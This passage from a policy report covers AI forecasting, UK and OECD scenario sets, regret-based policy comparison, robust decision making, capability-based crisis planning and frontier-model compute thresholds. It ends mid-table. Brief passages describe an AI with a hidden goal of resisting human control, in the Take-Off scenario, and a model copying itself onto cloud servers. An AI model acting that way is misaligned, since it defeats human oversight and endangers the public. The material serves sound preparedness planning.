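Surveys of AI researchers are one source of forecasts. In a 2023 survey, the median date for an even chance of AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The 2023 median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap between the two 2023 answers is reasonable, because employers might take decades to adopt a machine that could do every job. Still, a planner who read only one of those answers would have very different expectations from a planner who read only the other.

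AI experts are not necessarily good at forecasting. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts and non-experts gave similar dates for human-level AI. It also found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction, although the data were limited.

A forecasting panel asks the same experts questions over several years, so that shifts in the answers come more from experts changing their minds than from different people answering. Some studies add *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records on short-term questions. They may know little about AI, and researchers have no good evidence on whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI deserves more weight. In one tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

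Prediction markets and forecasting websites update faster than surveys, often within days of a major release. They have a good record on clear, short-term questions. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But forecasting websites need questions that someone can eventually settle, so they use a narrower and easier definition of AGI than most researchers do, which probably makes the forecast date earlier. Real-money markets also tie up a bettor's stake until the question is settled, so few people trade on distant events and a rich trader can move the price.

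Forecasters' good short-term record suggests that regulators should ask them smaller questions, such as "Will a model complete this company's network attack test by next June?" Everyone can check the answer, and forecasters can build a record on a series of such questions, which is not yet possible for AGI.

### Sudden jumps

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues challenged 2022 research on "emergent" abilities, arguing that all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates sudden jumps in ability. When they instead measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, the jumps became smooth curves.

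That debate is mostly over, but the arithmetic is still useful. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step, the completion rate is 8%, and at 99% it is 61%. A forecaster who measures success at individual steps can therefore see the danger approaching while models still complete almost no attacks.

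Frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, rose very fast in 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

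Extrapolating from the March scores would have been useless, because scores near zero show almost no trend. The history of other tests was a better guide. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach near-maximum scores on leading benchmarks within two years of release. The best model had reached about 85% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, by February 2026.

It is less certain how much of the jump reflects a general improvement in reasoning. Developers can train for the style of a well-known test, and the 30-point difference between Astra's two scores came from the setup around the model. But regulators still have to consider the setup, since a malicious user can also build better software around a model.

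### Changes of pace

The rate of progress can also change without a sudden jump in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time "reasoning" models arrived, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allowed few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not directed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of task.

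METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed look inside a developer. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

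Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If that rate continued, Anthropic's models would improve as much during a two-year rulemaking as they would have in nearly four years at the earlier pace. METR's estimate across all developers was lower, at 1.4 times.

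METR guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning that OpenAI had got earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced this training in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in speed in late 2025.

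Both explanations fit the faster pace of the past year, but they lead to different forecasts. If AI is speeding up the research, better models could make progress faster still. If Anthropic got a one-time benefit from a new training method, the pace may level off. Outsiders cannot easily decide between them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

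Asking staff how much AI helps them would not give a reliable answer. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has changed more sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of the company's models for METR. They measured the logarithm of how poorly each model predicts OpenAI's own code. This fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, an improvement that used to take a year takes about seven weeks.

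This may also be a one-time gain. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing capacity at once. gw does not claim to know this, but thinks anyone proposing a more dramatic explanation should first rule it out. A planner who extended the new slope to 2028 would be assuming that OpenAI had another large backlog to draw on, or that something else would produce similar gains.

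Capability indexes have not shown a break matching the fall in loss. In December METR hypothesized that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text while they work on a problem, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until researchers understand the gap, the fall in loss is a reason to test new models sooner, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous they will be.

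### Why many experts still give distant dates

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

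These dates can be consistent with rapid progress on METR's tasks because the milestone covers every occupation, so one difficult occupation is enough to delay it even if AI has surpassed professionals in all the others. Many occupations involve long relationships, unclear goals and results that nobody can score automatically, and the measures showing the fastest progress leave all of these out.

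Uneven ability does not explain the whole gap, though. Suppose AI's time horizon in the hardest occupation is a thousand times shorter than in software. Making up that difference would take ten doublings, or about two and a half years at the fastest recent rate and six years at the older one. Even at one doubling a year, AI would reach its present software performance in that occupation by 2036. Someone who expects 2050 must also think that progress will slow, that the hardest work needs something time horizons do not capture, or that matching professionals takes much more than today's software performance.

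The panel may be right about one of these, or it may be repeating the old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, since 2050 is 24 years after the poll. Either way, the forecast is little help in predicting when a model will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack. A model would not need to outperform lawyers or teachers to do that, so 2050 would be a poor deadline for safeguards.

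### The EU's forecasting duty

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign the Code to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached (Measure 1.1(2)(c)). A risk tier is a level of danger that the developer defines, usually by what a model can do. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) published a template for developers' safety documents, based mainly on the Code, that includes a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers".

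Uncertainty about where a risk tier should begin can matter as much as uncertainty about the speed of progress. In an invented example, a developer's best model scores 20 on a test of cyberattack skill and the next tier starts at 80, so the score must double twice. If the doubling time is between three and seven months, the developer should expect to reach the tier in 6 to 14 months. If its engineers think the danger might begin at 40 instead, the range becomes 3 to 14 months.

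Even after models cross a capability threshold, people may disagree about when they did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds by July.

A regulator also needs to know when the first developer will reach a dangerous level of capability, which can be much sooner than any single developer's estimate suggests. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of reaching that level within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, it could be as low as 20%. The regulator can't determine from separate forecasts which figure is closer to the truth.

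Pooling the forecasts could help. The Code allows developers to use estimates they produce together. In March 2026, pooling anonymised forecasts was proposed in the Code's Signatory Taskforce, where the EU AI Office meets the companies that signed. Anonymity matters because a forecast can reveal a company's release plans. But there are so few frontier developers that competitors might still guess who gave an unusually early date. The companies would also have to forecast the same event, which is difficult while each defines its own tiers.

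There is little public sign that the proposal has advanced. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the 17 July meeting covered monitoring models in use, how developers may respond to unsafe releases by competitors, and copyright. The article does not mention pooled forecasts.

If the plan goes ahead, the AI Office should ask for the full spread of answers. If five companies expect to reach a common danger level in 4, 6, 8, 12 and 30 months, the median is 8 months, but a safeguard that takes 6 months to set up would come too late for the first company.

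### From forecasts to scenarios

Sarma and colleagues rate the available signals by how consistent and independent they are, which is different from how accurately they predict a date.

| Signal | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Growth in training computation | High |
| Investment in AI | High |
| Movement of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates | High |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low |
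| Forecasts of economic effects | Low |

The third rating is the most debatable. Surveys, markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, but the people behind them read the same news and often one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Investment is not fully independent evidence either, because the companies spending the most on AI often make the boldest predictions about it.

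Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios (descriptions of possible futures for testing plans) rather than to optimise a policy around one date. Military planners already work this way, preparing for an attack they consider unlikely if it would be serious enough, without first agreeing on its probability.

A forecast is more useful when it is conditional on a decision. An agency that knows only that there is a 20% chance of a dangerous model appearing next year cannot judge whether its rule would help. It would learn more by asking how that chance changes if developers must test models before staff use them, or if a new data centre opens a year late.

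In the earlier example, the agency could check whether its draft rule would work at both the slowest growth rate, which gives a horizon of 130 hours, and the fastest, which gives one of 2,700 hours. If the draft works only at the slower rate, the agency knows which part to redesign, even without knowing which rate is right.

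## Building scenarios and testing policies against them

An agency can use a range of growth rates to estimate how capable models might become, but not to predict who will own them, whether anyone will be able to download them, or whether other governments will cooperate. A wrong assumption about any of these can make a rule fail, so planners write scenarios that cover all of these questions and check how a policy would fare in each.

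The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has produced two sets of AI scenarios. It drafted the first set quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026.

### How GO-Science builds a scenario

Scenario building begins with a list of important factors in AI's future that nobody can predict with confidence. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) lists 27, from whether AI will improve itself to how far countries will rely on global supply chains. Analysts grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": what AI can do, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed.

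The analysts then turned each critical uncertainty into an axis, with an extreme but plausible outcome for 2030 at each end. The access axis, for example, runs from large technology companies controlling the leading models to start-ups and open-source developers running many of their own. Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations.

To shorten the list, they compared the outcomes in pairs and eliminated combinations that made little sense. This technique, called morphological analysis, works quickly because ruling out one pair of outcomes rules out every combination that contains it. If the analysts had decided that unsafe AI could not coexist with strong international cooperation, for example, they would have removed eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes could still take any value. That decision might have been a mistake, since accidents can push governments to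 cooperate, as they do in one of the 2026 scenarios.

Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting, so these five are not necessarily the most likely futures.

The team then wrote a narrative for each scenario, adding detail that the two-ended axes leave out and explaining how the scenario came about. They included no new action by the UK government, so a department can add its own policy and see what changes. They also avoided largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action.

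### The five scenarios of June 2026

For the second set, the Government Office for Science kept this framework but separated job losses from adoption, since how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects employment. The revised framework has six axes, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
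| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough judgments. Slow Burn has a 3 for access in its narrative but a 2 in an annex to the report. The scores are also relative, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

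- **Slow Burn.** Progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and current model designs. AI writes nearly all code, but organisations give it little autonomy, and defenders mostly keep pace with attackers.
- **Open Frontier.** Models are no more capable than in Slow Burn, but the best open-weight ones nearly match the best closed ones, and companies in many countries compete. Criminals and states automate cyberattacks that last for weeks. Western rules carry little weight with the leading Chinese systems.
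- **Augmented Growth.** AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people still supervise most tasks and unemployment stays stable. Dangerous incidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards, though they struggle to confirm who is complying.
- **Transformation Economy.** AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth, but two US companies supply most users. Unemployment in Britain reaches the level of a recession while much of the profit goes abroad.
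- **Take-Off.** From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems. One of them has acquired a hidden goal of resisting human control, and it already runs critical systems.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 on capability, so a regulator who watched only capability could not tell them apart. One is more dangerous than the other mostly because of who can get the models and remove their safeguards. Many proposals for frontier rules begin with capability, and comparing these two scenarios is a good test of whether they should also consider access.

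Comparing the two sets shows how quickly scenarios become outdated. In 2023, the low end of the capability axis was a system that answered requests under human oversight. By 2026, AI agents were already completing long tasks on their own. Existing systems had already passed the low end of the old axis, so the team raised it. They also raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario about mass job losses, since AI cannot replace many workers at firms that do not use it. They added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, partly to balance the risks with opportunities.

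GO-Science's 2023 scenarios included "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which developers release highly capable but unreliable open-source models. It scored 5 for both capability and access. In the revised set, GO-Science merged that scenario's themes into Take-Off, where the notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, so no scenario now combines the most capable AI with the widest access. This is a serious gap for a regulator of frontier models, because open-weight releases are irreversible.

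The scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that law, culture or scarce computing power could prevent this. A department worried about an extremely capable model that only its developer uses would have to write that scenario itself.

### Four trajectories from the OECD

The UK scenarios vary politics and economics as well as technology. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, concentrates on what AI will be able to do. It describes four trajectories and illustrates each with AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks in mid-2030.

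- **Progress stalls: 4 hours.** Developers reach basic limits soon after 2025. The historical comparison is the passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960.
- **Progress slows: 2 days.** Improvements continue but become harder to find, as happened with new antibiotics after the 1960s.
- **Progress continues: 24 days.** AI keeps improving at its recent pace, much as computer chips did for five decades.
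- **Progress accelerates: more than a month.** New methods, larger training runs and AI's own help with research speed up progress. The comparison is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster after 2000.

The "days" here are evidently 24-hour days. Hobbs and colleagues start from a horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, using information up to October 2025. Over the 56 months to mid-2030, the horizon doubles eight times and reaches about 585 hours, which is 24 full days or nearly 15 working weeks of 40 hours. A planner who read "24 days" as eight-hour working days would underestimate the horizon by a factor of three.

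These figures were already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. METR measured that month's new models at 6.5 and 12 hours, both above the paper's 2030 level for the scenario in which progress stalls. If growth continues at the rate METR has estimated since 2023, the time horizon would reach the "continues" level around February 2028, more than two years early.

A planner can still use the shapes of the four trajectories by restarting each curve from the latest measurement. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off, so a plateau is still possible at a higher level. The fastest curve needs particular care because its timing depends on how much quicker each doubling is than the last. The paper uses 10%, a figure it calls "relatively arbitrary". The scenario arrives in 2027 if each doubling is 30% quicker, in 2034 if it is 3% quicker,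 and in 2037 if there is no acceleration.

Hobbs and colleagues also break capability into nine abilities, including memory, social interaction and physical manipulation, and add scenarios in which some abilities lag behind the others. In one, "Forgetful AI", models reason well but cannot reliably learn anything new after training. Such a model might still write dangerous software but fail to manage a months-long campaign. The OECD paper is therefore more useful for deciding which abilities to test, while the UK scenarios are more useful for deciding whether a rule would reach the people who have them.

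### Why the scenarios come without odds

Neither set of scenarios includes probabilities. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected AI to reach the levels in "slows" or "continues". But all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and they had little confidence in their predictions. The Government Office for Science treated likelihoods as outside the scope of its report. Its scenarios also overlap, and the future may move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

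People still weight scenarios when no probabilities are given. Of the UK's five scenarios, two involve a slowdown, two a continuation and one a take-off. A department that gives all five equal attention is acting as though a slowdown had a 40% chance and a take-off 20%, only because of how many scenarios of each kind are in the set. It makes more sense to test a policy against the scenarios without probabilities first, and then ask how likely a scenario would have to be to change the choice of policy.

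### Putting a draft rule through the scenarios

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises, including backcasting and shock tests. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a shock test, they ask what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected occurred. One of the Office's examples is a system of safety checks, agreed with the leading developers, that fails because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose model across all its possible uses.

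Stress-testing, also called wind-tunnelling, is the most useful exercise for a regulator with a draft rule. The UK government's template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), is a grid with a row for each policy option and a column for each scenario. Officials mark each cell "Robust", "Modify" or "Will not work".

As an illustration, take a rule under which a British agency must examine every frontier model before the public can use it.

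- In Slow Burn, the rule is robust, though the agency spends money examining models that turn out to be manageable.
- In Open Frontier, it will not work for much of the market. Anyone can download a capable foreign model that the agency has never seen.
- In Augmented Growth, it is robust, because allies share standards and can use one another's results.
- In Transformation Economy, it needs modifying. Britain depends on two US companies, so it needs an agreement that gives its examiners access.
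- In Take-Off, it needs modifying more drastically. The US partnership uses the best systems for months before the public can, and the danger begins during that time. The examination would have to come before internal use.

The two modifications are more useful than the verdicts. The draft originally applied only to public release. After the test, the drafters know that they need to cover internal use and negotiate access abroad, and that open-weight models need a separate policy.

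However, the Augmented Growth scenario may make the rule look better than it is. The scenarios are supposed to contain no new UK policy, but this one includes safety standards agreed by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, so it already contains some of the government action being tested.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were credible. This selection suited the department because it was asking how the health system should use advanced AI. A safety regulator should hesitate to copy it, because it omits Slow Burn, which shows the burden of unnecessary rules, and Open Frontier, which shows the misuse of downloadable models.

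### Comparing policies by regret

Planners need another way to choose among several imperfect policies, because "Robust" and "Modify" do not rank them. One way is to estimate each policy's loss in each scenario, then subtract the loss from the best policy for that scenario. The difference is the policy's regret in that scenario. A cautious planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

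The losses below are invented and include both harm from AI and the cost of the rule. The mandatory review covers internal use as well as public release. Regret is in brackets.

| Policy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 (0) | 6 (2) | 4 (2) | 6 (2) | 10 (5) | 5 |
| Mandatory review | 4 (4) | 5 (1) | 3 (1) | 4 (0) | 5 (0) | 4 |
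| Disclosure plus funded testing capacity | 1 (1) | 4 (0) | 2 (0) | 4 (0) | 7 (2) | 2 |

In the Take-Off scenario, for example, the best available policy is mandatory review, with a loss of 5. Disclosure and testing has a loss of 7, so its regret is 2. That is its largest regret in any scenario, and it is chosen because every other policy has a larger maximum regret. It is robust in the sense that it does acceptably in every scenario, although it is not the best choice for the most dangerous one.

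The result depends heavily on the estimated loss from disclosure and testing in Take-Off. If that loss is more than 9, mandatory review becomes the better choice. At a loss of 10, for example, the largest regret for disclosure and testing rises to 5, while mandatory review has the smallest, at 4. An agency with time for only one more study should therefore examine how well its testers could respond to a sudden take-off.

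Officials can also use the table to see how much the odds matter. If the other four scenarios are equally likely, mandatory review has the lower expected loss only when the chance of Take-Off exceeds about 38%. If the loss in that cell is 10, the threshold falls to 20%. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 15% can still agree on a policy, since both estimates are below both thresholds.

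A well-known flaw of minimising the largest regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option wins. Suppose someone adds a ban on new frontier models, with a loss of 1 in Take-Off and 9 everywhere else. The ban's largest regret is 9, so it would not be chosen. But it reduces the lowest loss in Take-Off from 5 to 1, which raises the largest regret of disclosure and testing to 6. Mandatory review, whose largest regret is still 4, now wins, so whoever draws up the list of options has some influence over the result.

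A planner who considered only the worst loss, not regret, would have chosen mandatory review from the start, because its loss never exceeds 5. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about avoiding disaster. How to weigh disaster against lost benefits is a question of values, and the public may have its own view. Participants in a small public engagement that GO-Science commissioned for the first scenarios put safety above capability.

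### Robust decision making

People can discuss five scenarios in a workshop, but a plan may fail in a future that none of them describes. To address this, Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. A computer generates hundreds to millions of futures, and analysts look for strategies that perform reasonably well across them.

Analysts need a list of uncertainties outside their control, a list of policies, a model of how the two interact, and measures of success. They run each policy through many combinations of the uncertain factors. Then they identify which conditions occur together when the policy fails, redesign the policy to cope with those conditions, and test it again. This method lets people start with a policy and debate only the assumptions that would make it fail, whereas forecasters usually agree on assumptions before choosing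 a policy.

We can extend the earlier invented example of a cyberattack test to 15 futures. The best model still scores 20 and the score still doubles every three to seven months, but the danger may now begin at a score of 40, 80 or 160. The table gives the number of months until the danger begins in each future.

| Danger begins at | 3-month doubling | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | 7 months |
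|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 80 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 160 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |

If a safeguard takes nine months to set up and the agency starts today, it arrives too late in seven of the 15 futures, five of them in the top row. If the agency cuts the lead time to six months by hiring staff in advance, the safeguard is too late in only three, all in the top row. A better estimate of the speed of progress would therefore help the agency less than evidence about where the danger begins.

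Real studies have many more variables, and their value depends on how accurately they model the effects of policies. Flood engineers understand fairly well how a higher dike changes the risk of flooding. Nobody has an equally good model of how a testing requirement changes what AI developers build, or whether they move their work elsewhere. Running a poor model a million times produces precise but unreliable results. The method is safest for narrow questions, such as lead times, where the arithmetic is clear.

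### Adaptive pathways and the Dutch delta

Lempert, Popper and Bankes also recommended strategies that change as evidence arrives. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) turned that idea into a planning method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They illustrated it with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, where water managers must prepare for floods and freshwater shortages without knowing how much the climate or the economy will change.

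Each action in such a plan has a tipping point, at which it no longer meets its goals. The planners work out when that point would come in different scenarios and which other actions would still be available. They draw the results like a metro map, with actions as lines and stations where they can change lines. They then choose what to do now, take steps to keep later options open and name the signs that would lead them to switch.

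In an invented example, a storm barrier works until the sea has risen another 50 cm, and replacing it takes 15 years. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, the barrier lasts 50 years and the government must decide on a replacement by year 35, after a rise of 35 cm. At 2 cm a year, the barrier lasts 25 years and the government must decide by year 10, after a rise of 20 cm. The government can plan without knowing today which rate is right, provided it measures both the level of the sea and how fast it is rising, and keeps builders off the land a larger barrier would need.

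A regulator could plan for frontier models in the same way, starting with disclosure and testing capacity and keeping mandatory review and stronger protection for likely targets as later options. The UK scenarios suggest watching the gap between a closed model's release and the arrival of an open-weight model that matches it. The Government Office for Science puts that gap at about three months currently. It grows to around 18 months in the Transformation Economy scenario and nearly closes in the Open Frontier scenario. The wider the gap, the more of the danger a regulator can cover by reviewing a handful of developers. If the gap closes, the money would do more good protecting hospitals and power grids.

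A second sign is who decides on access. In Transformation Economy, a country's political relations influence whether it gets the best models. The US ordered the suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models three days before the UK report was published. Access began to return within weeks, so this one event is weak evidence of a lasting change, but several would give a British agency reason to seek a formal agreement.

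Dutch planners have an advantage over AI regulators because the sea rises slowly and anyone can measure it. AI capabilities are harder to measure because a developer can keep its best model private, and METR's time-horizon estimates become unreliable above 16 hours. Regulators therefore need signs of AI progress from several sources, and must require developers to report some of them.

### Planning for capabilities

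Scenarios can also show what a government must be able to do when prevention fails. Defence and homeland security agencies already plan this way, using a method called capability-based planning. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, someone would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the cloud company shut the machines down. A government can prepare all of this without estimating how likely the event is.

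In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried the method on four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no distinctions and looked for published scenarios to fit all eight combinations. For loss of control, for example, they varied whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible and whether the AI had begun to improve itself. The full library has 28 scenarios.

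They then listed 65 government capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, raters first ask three questions:

1. Does the capability meet a need in this scenario?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
3. Would the response fail without it?

They then score the capability from 1 to 3 for its effectiveness and for the harm it might do to others. With the same ratings, someone who wants to insure against the worst case can choose different capabilities than someone who wants to avoid side effects.

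The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of them at once, with no realistic substitute for any, so missing one could make the whole response fail. Biological scenarios required few, partly because existing institutions could do some of the work.

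Coordination ranked near the top under most selection rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful in many scenarios and rarely did harm. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. This makes sense because coordination does not itself stop a model, but responders need to know whom to contact before they can start containing it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis now, which would cost little.

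The numbers deserve little weight, as the team acknowledges. The result of 12 out of 13 covers only the capabilities they rated, and the proportion could differ across all 65. The researchers did the rating themselves and were guessing about actions that no state has ever taken. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, they preferred the more severe one, and most of the library resembles Take-Off more than Slow Burn. The method also identifies only which capabilities governments need, not which ones a particular government has or when to start paying for them.

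Its best feature is that others can check and extend it. A complete set of ratings would cover 65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations, which is a large but manageable job for a panel of experts. If coordination still ranked highly afterwards, governments could start with it without first agreeing on which AI danger is most likely.

### How scenario planning fails

Governments have used scenarios to plan for other dangers, with mixed results. The US Department of Homeland Security derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which tilted the list towards terrorist attacks and away from other threats. A set of AI scenarios drawn up just after a major cyberattack could easily give too much weight to cyberattacks. It helps to choose the axes along which the scenarios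 will vary before collecting them, because everyone can then see which combinations have no scenario.

The American scenarios, which dated from the mid-2000s, also weren't updated when the threats changed, and they kept shaping the capability list long afterwards. Britain has done better with AI by rewriting its scenarios after about three years, but that is still slow for a field in which the OECD paper's software figures were out of date after about four months.

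Britain's preparations for a pandemic failed in a different way. Influenza headed the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had correctly identified a pandemic as a leading danger. But they did not prepare for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. A plan that depends on isolating people who feel ill does little against such a disease. Officials needed to plan for several different pandemics, including some that spread in unfamiliar ways. AI regulators would make a similar mistake if they prepared for a cyberattack by a criminal using a public model and assumed that the same plan would work for a model acting on its own inside the company that developed it.

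The national risk assessment also handles new dangers poorly. It ranks threats by likelihood and impact, and leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. It can omit a danger from AI just because nobody can justify an estimate of its likelihood. The public register treats AI as a long-term trend that worsens other risks, not as a possible emergency in its own right.

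Mengesha and colleagues found no public body responsible for working out what the UK government as a whole must be able to do in an AI crisis. The National Capabilities Assessment could fill this gap. In 2026, the Cabinet Office used it to examine all 23 of the UK's emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team try to find flaws in the results. Mengesha and colleagues propose supplying the assessment with AI scenarios and revising them whenever agreed warning signs appear.

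## Deciding which future models a rule covers

A British agency with a duty to examine every frontier model, as in the earlier stress test, would first have to define "frontier model". The definition would have to fit models that nobody has built yet, and developers would need to know in good time whether it included theirs. Lawmakers have four main options. They can count the computation used to train a model, measure what the model can do, look at its developer's size or spending, or let officials designate models case by case.

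Governments must also decide whether a rule should cover the most advanced models at any given time or any model above a fixed level of danger. The two are easy to confuse while the most advanced models are also the most dangerous. But in a few years, a cheap model from a minor company may have the capabilities that alarm governments today. The EU takes the first approach. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe systemic risks, which the EU's strictest rules target, as specific to the most advanced models. California does the same, but its legislature conceded in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that less advanced models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it may then need another law.

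### The figures in the law

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (FLOP). A developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

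California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and added a revenue test. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks of internal use.

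The first version of New York's law also covered smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million (A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The governor thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and in March 2026 signed amendments that bring it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no distillation clause. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two figures as California's law. The Illinois act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, adds yearly independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier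 AI*).

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test for extra duties | Other ways to cover a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
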